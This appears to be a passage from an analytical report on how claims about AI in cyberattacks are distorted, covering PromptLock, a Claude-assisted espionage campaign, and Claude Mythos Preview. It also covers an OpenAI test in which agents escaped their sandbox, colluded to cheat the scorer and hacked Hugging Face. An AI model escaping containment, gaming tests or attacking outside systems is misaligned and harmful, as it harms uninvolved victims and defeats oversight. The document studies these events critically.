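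One company's figure for the emails it had examined became a figure for all social engineering worldwide. The emails that criminals send to that company's customers may differ from the emails other people get, and they provide no information about phone calls. As in the ransomware paper, the wording was more careful in the body than in the summary. The EU agency did at least keep the word "reportedly," which helps distinguish this figure from the summary's other percentages, most of which come from the agency's own collection of 4,875 incidents.

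CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across europe* dropped "reportedly" and stated the worldwide figure as fact. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* presented it as ENISA's claim, without attributing it to the company it came from. Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* quoted the narrower sentence from the body of ENISA's report, which was available to anyone who read past the summary.

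KnowBe4's *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe* (2025) then quoted the 80 percent as a finding by the EU agency, without mentioning that the agency's footnote led back to KnowBe4. A customer who saw both the company's report and this post would seem to have two sources, one of them a public authority, although the figure came from KnowBe4 in both cases.

### Faulty references

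Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, also found broken links in two of the agency's reports from October and November 2025. heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, drawing on *Der Spiegel*, gives the count for one of them as 26 of 492 footnotes, or about 5 percent. One broken link to a Microsoft page contained the name APT29 for a Russian hacking group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. The researchers took this as a sign that a language model had made up the address.

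The agency accepted responsibility for "deficiencies," blamed human error, and said that AI had been allowed to make "minor editorial revisions." heise described this as an admission of "numerous hallucinated sources," but none of the agency's statements it quotes go that far. The researchers' inference is still plausible, because outdated links don't usually contain a name their owner never uses.

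*The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from Stanford University's security center, CISAC, reports that a revised version corrected some links. The log at the end of the *Threat Landscape* records edits to the references in December 2025 and January 2026. The worldwide phishing figure is still in the summary.

Christian Dietrich, one of the German researchers, said that a single click would have exposed the bad links. The error in the phishing figure is harder to find because KnowBe4's report is real and contains a similar number. Finding it requires reading the report and comparing what KnowBe4 measured with the claim that cites it. An agency can therefore fix its references without correcting the more serious error.

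### AI in ransomware in 2026

No incident data from 2026 provide a sound replacement for the 80 percent figure. The security company Sophos searched its cases for signs of AI and found 38 relevant ones, including a ransomware intrusion through a SonicWall device. It excluded 25 cases in which harmless AI programming tools had triggered an alarm and 27 that mentioned AI only incidentally, all of which a keyword count would have included. The 38 include attacks that merely abused an AI brand, such as a fake Claude website that installed malicious software. The count doesn't show what share of all attacks use AI, let alone what share of ransomware attacks do.

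People in the field also mean different things by "AI-powered ransomware." Some use the term for malicious software that queries a language model while it runs. The Cloud Security Alliance quotes an expert who said that this "isn't widespread yet," because large models need powerful hardware and small ones involve compromises. Robert McArdle of the security company Trend Micro told SC Magazine UK that the samples behind recent reports had come from academic research, not real attacks. Those reports had again presented a proof of concept as criminal activity.

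Others use the term whenever criminals use AI at any stage of an attack, and there is evidence that some do. ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security managers, reports that in 2025 a ransomware group called Global promoted AI chatbots to attract affiliates and put more pressure on victims. Beaumont's "not a thing" is therefore too strong if it refers to criminals' use of AI in general, though it may have been close to right about the malicious software itself.

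A usable percentage would require responders to record for each attack whether they found evidence of AI, looked and found none, or couldn't tell, which might well be the most common answer.

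## Reports of AI systems hacking by themselves

A report that an AI system hacked something "by itself" may mean only that no person typed each command, which has been true of computer viruses for decades. It may also mean that the AI chose its methods, chose its victim, or pursued an aim nobody had given it. Retellings often replace one meaning with another, as three cases show. PromptLock was a university prototype that a security company announced as the first AI-powered ransomware. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that spies had used its model Claude in a campaign against real organizations. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test.

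| | PromptLock | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | University researchers | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | OpenAI, which set a hacking test |
| Who chose the target? | No real target | Human operators | The AI agents |
| What did people control along the way? | Prompts written in advance | Perhaps four to six decisions per campaign | Nothing, until OpenAI noticed |
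| Who was harmed? | No known victims | A handful of about 30 targets | Hugging Face and, less severely, several other services |

### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET found an unfamiliar program on VirusTotal, a public site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. The program, PromptLock, sent prompts to a freely available language model, which wrote scripts to search a computer's files and copy or encrypt them. On August 27 ESET (2025) announced "the first AI-powered ransomware." In the same press release, it called PromptLock a proof of concept but added that the threat was "very real."

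ESET didn't know who had written PromptLock. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and colleagues had created it to show that language models could carry out a complete ransomware attack. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* traced the confusion to the researchers' upload of their prototype. After the researchers got in touch, ESET (2025) updated its research blog on September 3. It acknowledged the academic study but maintained that the samples were "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware."

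ESET's claim of a "first ransomware" depends on what counts as ransomware. The code could encrypt files, but nobody is known to have used it for extortion, and NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* describes it as "not actual malware but a research prototype." ESET can defend its wording, but many readers will take "first ransomware" to mean the first attack.

Some retellings made PromptLock sound more independent than ESET had described it. ESET's press release said that the program chose between copying and encrypting data "based on predefined text prompts." Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) said that it "can decide on its own" whether to do either "or even destroy data." This description omits the predefined prompts and presents data destruction as a working function, though ESET thought it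 had not yet been implemented. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* mentioned the hard-coded prompts, but its subheading credited "hackers" with finding a use for local AI models.

ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025), a public notice from Thailand, kept the caveat that PromptLock was a proof of concept but wrongly described its built-in prompts as prompt injection. PromptLock carried its own instructions, so advice on preventing prompt injection wouldn't help against it.

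Some accounts of the correction then overstated ESET's mistake. Infosecurity Magazine updated its original story to explain that ESET had not known the code came from academia, and that this had led to "the initial belief it was criminal malware." NYU Tandon later wrote in *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* that ESET had mistaken the prototype for "an active threat." But ESET had called it a proof of concept from the start.

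According to the same NYU page, Google has since observed AI-powered malware in real use, so it would also be wrong to conclude from the PromptLock correction that such malware exists only in universities.

### Claude and the espionage campaign

Anthropic's threat report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 real organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

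Anthropic also published a shorter web summary with the same title, which describes the best-known figure differently. According to the full report, the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of "tactical operations," the hands-on work of scanning networks, breaking in and sorting stolen data. According to the summary, it performed 80 to 90 percent "of the campaign." The campaign also included choosing targets and building the software that ran the AI, both of which people did. The summary describes these human roles a few paragraphs earlier, but someone who repeats only the percentage will leave them out.

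The summary also made Claude's mistakes sound less serious. According to the full report, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data," and the operators had to check everything it claimed to have found. In the summary, Claude "didn't always work perfectly" and "occasionally" invented credentials. Both texts describe such errors as still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

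The shared title claims more than either text does. "AI-orchestrated" suggests that Claude directed the operation. One passage of the full report does describe Claude dividing attacks into tasks for other copies of itself. Another describes the attackers' own software keeping track of the attack and moving it from phase to phase, while Claude carried out specific technical actions on human instructions. People also approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what to take.

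### What "80 to 90 percent" could measure

Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not publish a calculation. It put the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort," which could refer to several things:

- Time: in one example in the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator 5 to 20 minutes. Claude's share of the working time in these examples is between 86 and 99 percent.
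- Actions: if Claude sends 5,000 requests and people give five approvals, Claude's share is 99.9 percent.
- Critical decisions: if only the approvals count, Claude's share is zero.

The share of actions is a particularly poor measure of independence because it doesn't capture whether a system adapts its work to what it finds. An ordinary scanning program that a person starts and leaves to probe thousands of addresses would also score above 99 percent. According to Anthropic, Claude differed from such a program in that it adapted, for example by writing code to exploit a particular flaw.

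Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. If Claude worked for four hours and the operators spent half an hour directing it, Claude's share of the total time would be 89 percent. If the operators spent another four hours planning the attack, using other tools and checking Claude's false claims, Claude's share would fall to 47 percent. Anthropic could not have seen most of that extra work.

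### The corrected request rate

The web summary originally said that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. The day after publication, Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original rate was probably at least several hundred times too high. Anthropic explained the error in a note at the bottom, which MIT Sloan did not do in its note about its ransomware paper.

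The speed mattered because Anthropic used it as evidence of autonomy. In its full report, Anthropic refers to "physically impossible request rates" and argues that the speed proves the attackers were using an autonomous model rather than asking one for advice. Several requests per second rule out a person typing every command, but a simple script can go that fast. Anthropic's better evidence was that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analyzing stolen files rather than explaining things to the operators.

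### What outsiders could check

Anthropic named no victims in its report and published no logs, prompts, or list of network addresses or files that other companies could look for on their own systems. The public evidence is thin by the standard that Brito and Watkins applied to earlier cyber warnings. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, since the report described Claude as able to do the work of "entire teams of experienced hackers" and recommended AI for defense.

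Some of this criticism has reasonable answers. Victims often have good reason to want confidentiality, and Anthropic says it shared information with them, the authorities and industry partners. The attackers mostly used standard open-source tools, so a list of their files might have caused false alarms about legitimate security testers. The story was also partly embarrassing for Anthropic, because spies had tricked its product into helping them. But the company could still have published a redacted log or explained how it arrived at 80 to 90 percent.

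The report is fairly good evidence that Claude did much of the hands-on work, but weak evidence of the exact share. Its broadest warning is that less experienced and less well-funded groups might now manage attacks on this scale. That is a forecast, since the group it describes was well funded, professionally coordinated and able to build its own attack software.

### The first accounts of the Hugging Face incident

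On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system." The intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models but advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

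The company didn't know which model was responsible and described an "attacker" who followed no usage policy. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported a shift "from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations." Readers could reasonably imagine that criminals had sent an AI agent to attack the company.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been running its models on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models had escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the internet, then broken into Hugging Face. No person had picked the target or ordered the attack, so in that respect the agents had been more independent than Hugging Face's first account suggested.

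OpenAI's statement uses neither "rogue" nor "escaped," and parts of it understate what happened. In its title, the two companies "partner to address security incident during model evaluation," which doesn't indicate whose models had attacked whom. The text correctly credits OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally, but it omits the sequence of events, which *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) later laid out. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face went public, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents began only on July 19, prompted by an internal alert.

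### How "rogue" became OpenAI's word

News outlets used stronger language and often attributed it to OpenAI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) wrote that OpenAI had "announced" that two of its models "had gone rogue." NPR's headline was *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Cluley's *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face* (2026) quotes another headline in which OpenAI "reveals" that an agent "hacked startup by itself." The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) carried the summary line "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own."

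Critics then faulted OpenAI for the word "rogue," although it came from the news coverage. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel paraphrased the companies' message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model." The criticism has some basis, because OpenAI's statement focuses on what the models did and describes the test environment as "highly isolated."

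Some of the dramatic wording was fair, including a *TIME* story's question about how OpenAI "lost control" of a model. OpenAI's agents spent days doing things that nobody at the company had authorized, before its security staff understood what was happening. ndurner's *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t* nevertheless includes the story among its examples of science-fiction coverage.

### What the August investigations changed

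On August 26, OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, published their own analysis the same day. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarized it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

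An agent here is one run of a model on one test problem. Most of the 700 agents were runs of a single internal model and could read one another's messages, though the figure can sound like 700 individuals who each decided to take part. The figure measures how far the activity spread, but it is little evidence of how many different AI systems would behave this way.

The investigators also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. OpenAI wrote in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions, but the agents had learned within hours how to produce an answer to any problem on the test. According to METR and Redwood, the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because a paper about ExploitGym suggested that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the attack didn't raise their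 scores.

Forlini reported the correction but called the attack an "elaborate cover up," which suggests the agents were hiding their conduct from people. Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of their deception targeted the scoring program. They did fake the results of some commands in more than 7 percent of the transcripts, but the fakes that investigators saw were tests and easy to notice.

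OpenAI's first statement mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed, more capable model. Investigators later attributed roughly 5 percent of the activity to Sol and most of the rest to a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Customers using Sol could easily have overestimated its role from the early coverage. But Sol's part wasn't trivial, since its agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

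### "Rogue," "escaped," "hacked" and "misconfigured"

Each of the common descriptions is accurate about part of the incident.

| Description | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| "Went rogue" | Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face | OpenAI had set a hacking task with reduced safeguards, and the agents were still trying to pass it |
| "Escaped" | The agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet | The agents were sending commands to outside computers, which is different from a model moving itself there |
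| "Hacked" | The agents entered another company's systems without permission and took private data | No person chose the victim |
| "Misconfigured" | OpenAI's isolation and monitoring were inadequate | The agents used previously unknown flaws, worked together and harmed an outside company |

"Hacked" is the most useful of these in a short headline because it describes what happened to the victim without suggesting why the AI did it. The headline also needs to say "during an OpenAI test", or readers will think criminals were responsible.

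By September, some accounts blamed people instead. *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (Bolt, 2026) appeared on the conservative site Townhall. The summary line attached to the story dropped "alleges" and called the incident "human error, not a rogue AI attack." In a Bluesky thread, Miers (2026) argued that most or all of the recent incidents came from engineers "misconfiguring their own testing environments" and compared the AI to a robot dog that nudges an already open door.

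These accounts include some important facts that had been left out. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or grasp its importance, and OpenAI resumed the tests after making repairs. The company had also given agents some problems that might have no solution, and let some agents reason at far greater length than its public products allow. The 898 problems included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the board. In Scientific American, an outside expert named Casper judged the system "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored."

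The agents started with exposed credentials at Hugging Face, but they exploited previously unknown flaws to get into its servers. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying that "the front door was left open." His comment was about accounts on other services, whose credentials someone had exposed publicly. Readers who apply it to the whole incident will underestimate what the agents could do.

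### Was the alarm overblown?

In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argues that commentators uncritically accepted the industry's story about the immense power of its agents. Higgins also rightly points out that OpenAI limited the independent investigation by METR and Redwood to one week of activity and to the agents' behavior, excluding the company's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of its response. METR and Redwood disclosed these limits and took no payment, but their report can't show how much OpenAI was at fault.

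Manach (2026), in *Le storytelling autour de la sécurité des agents IA*, objects that the investigators had no cybersecurity expertise and already believed that AI might wipe out humanity. People who expect AI to misbehave may read too much into an ambiguous transcript. But much of the investigators' report consists of counts and quoted messages, and OpenAI reached similar conclusions about the agents' conduct. OpenAI's report only partly confirms theirs, though, because it drew on their work.

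Higgins also makes a factual mistake in the other direction, writing that the agents coordinated "as they were instructed to do." OpenAI says the agents were supposed to work separately and that the message board was unauthorized.

The article also dismisses a post by the US congressman Ted Lieu, who wrote that agents "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack." Lieu's melodramatic language overstates the finding by making the agents sound like a military unit, but the investigators' summary contains something close to each claim. One agent organized a large part of the cheating, and some agents recruited "sacrificial" ones to end their test runs early and gather information about the scorer. Higgins therefore understated the finding by treating the post as fantasy.

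Other skeptics claimed that the whole incident was a marketing stunt. Platformer called this "ridiculous," pointing out that OpenAI had lost control of its models and taken days to notice, and that law enforcement was involved. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion before it knew OpenAI was involved. It is more plausible that OpenAI's account also served as advertising. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley advised readers to separate "the technical evidence from the marketing narrative," and added that the marketing doesn't make the findings untrue.

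Buckley mainly argued that the models had developed no agenda of their own. If someone throws a ball for a dog and leaves the garden gate open, the dog may fetch an easier ball from the park, and nobody would say it had gone rogue. But Buckley still took the models' hacking ability seriously. Katerina Mitrokotsa, another expert in the article, also rejected the word "rogue" but was most concerned that the victim was a company with no part in the test.

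In reply to this kind of argument, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* says that "only doing what it was told" is true in some sense but misses the point. OpenAI gave the models a goal and presumably never thought to forbid breaking into other companies. People can't list every forbidden method in advance, so a system that will use any method they forgot to forbid is dangerous even if it has no aims of its own. Haggstrom's *Going rogue*, a response to the Live Science article, calls the incident the clearest "warning shot" so far. OpenAI used the same phrase in August.

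The transcripts published in August support this side of the argument. In the reasoning that models write as they work, one agent described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and then added "Yet goal solution." Another wrote that its task covered a particular target, "not external HF," and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This text doesn't prove that an AI has intentions in the human sense, but it shows that some agents wrote down the limits of their task and that this didn't reliably stop the attack. The dog in Buckley's analogy, by contrast, doesn't know that the park is off limits. The analogy was reasonable in July, when none of these transcripts were public.

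OpenAI's report omitted the prompt, as Forlini noted, so outsiders still can't compare what the agents did with their exact instructions. That makes it hard to defend either the claim that the agents did just what people told them or the claim that they defied a direct order.

Poor configuration and the model's behavior can both contribute to the same incident. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a test environment has a gap, and a 50 percent chance that the agents use a gap if there is one. The chance of a break-out is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent, and halving either number reduces it to 5 percent. If poor configuration were the only cause, a company with a well-built test environment could run the same model without concern. But if the model's behavior also contributed, some of the risk would remain wherever the model runs, including on a customer's computer that nobody has isolated.

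## Claude Mythos Preview and the argument over its hacking ability

Three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic announced a model whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous for general release. On April 7, 2026, it began offering Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations under a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. More than 40 received access, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, was also using the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Some news writers described the model as terrifying that month, while others reported that government testers doubted it was, although both groups had largely the same evidence.

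### What Anthropic claimed and what it published

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that, when a user told it to, the model could find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in every major operating system and web browser. Exploiting a flaw means using it to make a program do something it shouldn't. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

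According to the same post, the model found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but it couldn't build a working exploit for any of them in several thousand scans. Its successful Linux attacks required an attacker who could already run programs on the machine. In some browser attacks, the model built the first stage by itself, and Anthropic's staff then worked with it to make the attack more severe.

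Outsiders could examine very little of this because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched, and describing them would have helped attackers. The best public example was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets anyone on the internet take complete control of a server running a common file-sharing service. Anthropic also published a model card, a 244-page document describing its tests of the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. But people without access to the model couldn't repeat the tests.

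Carlini and colleagues published hashes of their reports on some of the secret flaws. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and even a slight change to the file produces a different string. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the company already had that exact report in April. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is serious or even real. Anthropic promised to release each report within 135 days of telling the affected party, and conceded that some of its claims were "difficult to verify."

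The claim that the model had found thousands of severe flaws was extrapolated from a sample of 198 reports. Professional reviewers had checked these and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that, if that rate held, the remaining reports would include more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. But the 198 were probably not a random selection, because Anthropic sent its reviewers the flaws it had ranked as most severe. This is a bigger problem than sampling error, since 198 random reports would put the true rate between about 84 and 93 percent.

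Quinn writes in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that Tom's Hardware used the small sample to argue that the claim was overblown and the model's image was a sales pitch. The criticism of the method was fair, but "thousands" has held up as a count, since Anthropic had disclosed more than 5,000 flaws by November. That total doesn't show how many were severe.

### The simulated company network

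*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the results of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that ran its own tests. In the main test, The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps to fully take over a simulated company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished any. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. With only ten attempts, its true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

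The network was an easier target than most real ones. It lacked active defenders and common security tools, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

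Two other caveats suggest the test may have understated the model's ability. AISI limited how much computing each attempt could use, and the model was still making progress when it reached the limit. The model failed a second test, Cooling Tower, which simulates a site with industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is little evidence that it couldn't attack the equipment.

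### Terrifying or doubtful

In his *New York Times* column, Thomas Friedman called Anthropic's decision to hold the model back a "terrifying warning sign." He wrote that if the model became widely available, every criminal and terrorist group would be able to "hack any major infrastructure system." Newport quotes the column in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, along with another outlet's headline about whether Mythos was an "AI nightmare waiting to happen." Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, described "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth" in an explainer video.

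Other writers used AISI's evaluation to question the alarm. Quinn wrote that the jury was "still out." Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* had a balanced headline but reported in its opening paragraphs that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks."

The table compares the most prominent claim in each account with the evidence behind it, which is Anthropic's announcement for the first two accounts and AISI's evaluation for the others.

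| Account | Claim | Caveats kept | Caveats lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Wide release would let any criminal group hack major infrastructure | The model was not widely available | Anthropic had described software flaws, not break-ins at infrastructure |
| Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* (quoting the video) | The model can break into almost any computer | "Almost" | Finding a flaw may not be enough to break in |
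| Quinn | The model fell short of the "doomsday scenario" | AISI couldn't tell how it would do against good defenses; more computing would help | No active defenders; no penalty for alerts |
| Help Net Security | The model can't reliably attack hardened networks | It outperformed earlier models | AISI had not tested it on a hardened network |

Wiblin later withdrew the line about almost any computer. He had reasoned that the model could apparently find serious flaws in all the main browsers and operating systems, much like the best state hacking groups, which can get into nearly any ordinary person's device if they try. But an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get in, and Anthropic had not published enough to show that the model could do this on every major system. iPhones are especially hard to break into, even for states. Wiblin still thought that AI had become a very serious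 matter for cybersecurity, and put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50 percent.

Quinn made smaller errors that both understated and overstated the model's ability. The line under the headline describes the model as struggling with "real‑world attack chains," but AISI had tested it only in simulations. Quinn also called the Cooling Tower failure a "false negative," which would mean that the model could attack industrial equipment. AISI had written only that the failure didn't settle whether it could.

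Help Net Security's error was to report a lack of evidence as evidence that the model lacked the ability. Bayes' rule shows why this doesn't follow. Let D be the claim that the model can take over a well-defended network. Then:

odds of D after the evidence = odds of D before × P(evidence if D is true) / P(evidence if D is false).

AISI didn't test the model on a well-defended network, so it was certain to report no successes there whether D was true or false. Both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

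The result on the weak network is some evidence about stronger ones, because a model that fails 7 of 10 attempts at an easy target will probably do worse against a hard one. If, for example, a model capable of beating good defenses would do that badly one time in five, and an incapable model four times in five, then someone who started out giving the model a 50 percent chance of being capable should lower that to 20 percent. That is a reason to doubt that the model can beat good defenses, but it falls well short of showing that it can't.

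### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The group distinguished finding a flaw from building an exploit for it, two skills that both sides had often treated as one.

The review found a real jump in exploit ability. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of building exploits, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

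Skeptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests. According to Epoch AI, this was partly because testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, and the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. AISI apparently tested the early version first. That version finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as did GPT-5.5. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 when AISI tested it.

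Another reason was that some of the tests were too easy to show the difference between the two models. Newport, a computer scientist, emphasized a benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent, calling the gain "solid incremental progress." But the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4 to 16.9 percent, and an improvement that large can look small near the top of a scale.

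The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical flaws recorded by 21 large organizations and found that the total was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models. If an organization spends about 3.6 times as much on searching and finds the same number of flaws per dollar, its total rises by 262 percent without any improvement in the model.

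Wiblin tried to separate these effects for Firefox. Its developers fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025. They fixed about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when they were using Opus 4.6 with a new search system, and 423 in April with Mythos Preview. The comparison suggests that both the search system and the newer model helped, but it doesn't adjust for how much computing the developers used each month.

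By contrast, Mythos Preview gave the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, one real low-severity flaw and four false positives. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced than earlier tools at finding problems. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that older AI tools were already good at finding flaws. Curl may also have had few flaws left for any tool to find, since it is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world.

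Some of the evidence against the model reached readers without its original caveats. Newport cited an experiment in which eight small, cheap models all recognized the FreeBSD flaw, and separately cited the head of Hugging Face for a similar result. A reader commented that both referred to the same experiment, run by the security company AISLE, so Newport had counted it twice. The reader also quoted AISLE's caveat that it had given the models the faulty code directly, often with hints. Mythos Preview had started with an entire program. Recognizing a flaw in a few preselected lines is much easier than finding those lines among thousands of files.

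The experiment also didn't address Mythos Preview's ability to combine the pieces of an attack into a complete one. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes that ability as the main concern. So even if cheap models find many of the same flaws, that doesn't show that Mythos Preview was nothing new.

### "NSA confirms"

In June the argument moved to a claim that almost nobody could check. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had privately told Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, about an authorized test of Mythos on government networks. Warner mentioned it at a banking committee hearing on June 11. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press story published by KIRO 7, quotes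 him as saying that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and reports that he said it took hours, not weeks. His sentence doesn't mention that the break-in was a test, so even an exact quotation leaves out the most important condition.

*The Economist* printed the quotation on June 14, according to The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026). Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* describes how it went viral a week later in posts that began "BREAKING: NSA confirms." The NSA had issued no statement.

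News accounts changed other details:

- Mishra (2026), in *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, dropped "almost" from the headline and attributed the systems to the NSA. Warner had said "our," which could mean systems anywhere in the government. The text below the headline restored the full quotation.
- Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* also named the NSA as the owner, but kept "reportedly," "almost all" and the fact that this was a red-team test, in which authorized people play the attacker.
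- Henderson, in *NSA chief reportedly says Anthropic's Mythos AI breached classified systems in hours*, gave June 11 as the date of the test. It was the date of the hearing.

The corrections began on June 21. Shashank Joshi, the defense editor of *The Economist*, wrote that he had quoted Warner accurately but that the line had lost its context on social media. Straight Arrow denied that a hostile break-in had occurred in an article headlined *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

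Some corrections went too far. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* used "debunk" for Joshi's clarification, although Joshi stood by the quotation and had corrected the impression of an outside attack. "NSA confirms" was also false, because the NSA had made no statement. Neither point showed that the model had failed to get into the systems. The outlet's other story, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, had an alarming headline but stated that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim. Virtual Uncle suggested, without giving evidence, that the test had used replicas of the real networks.

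On June 23 an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reported the distinction clearly in its opening paragraphs.

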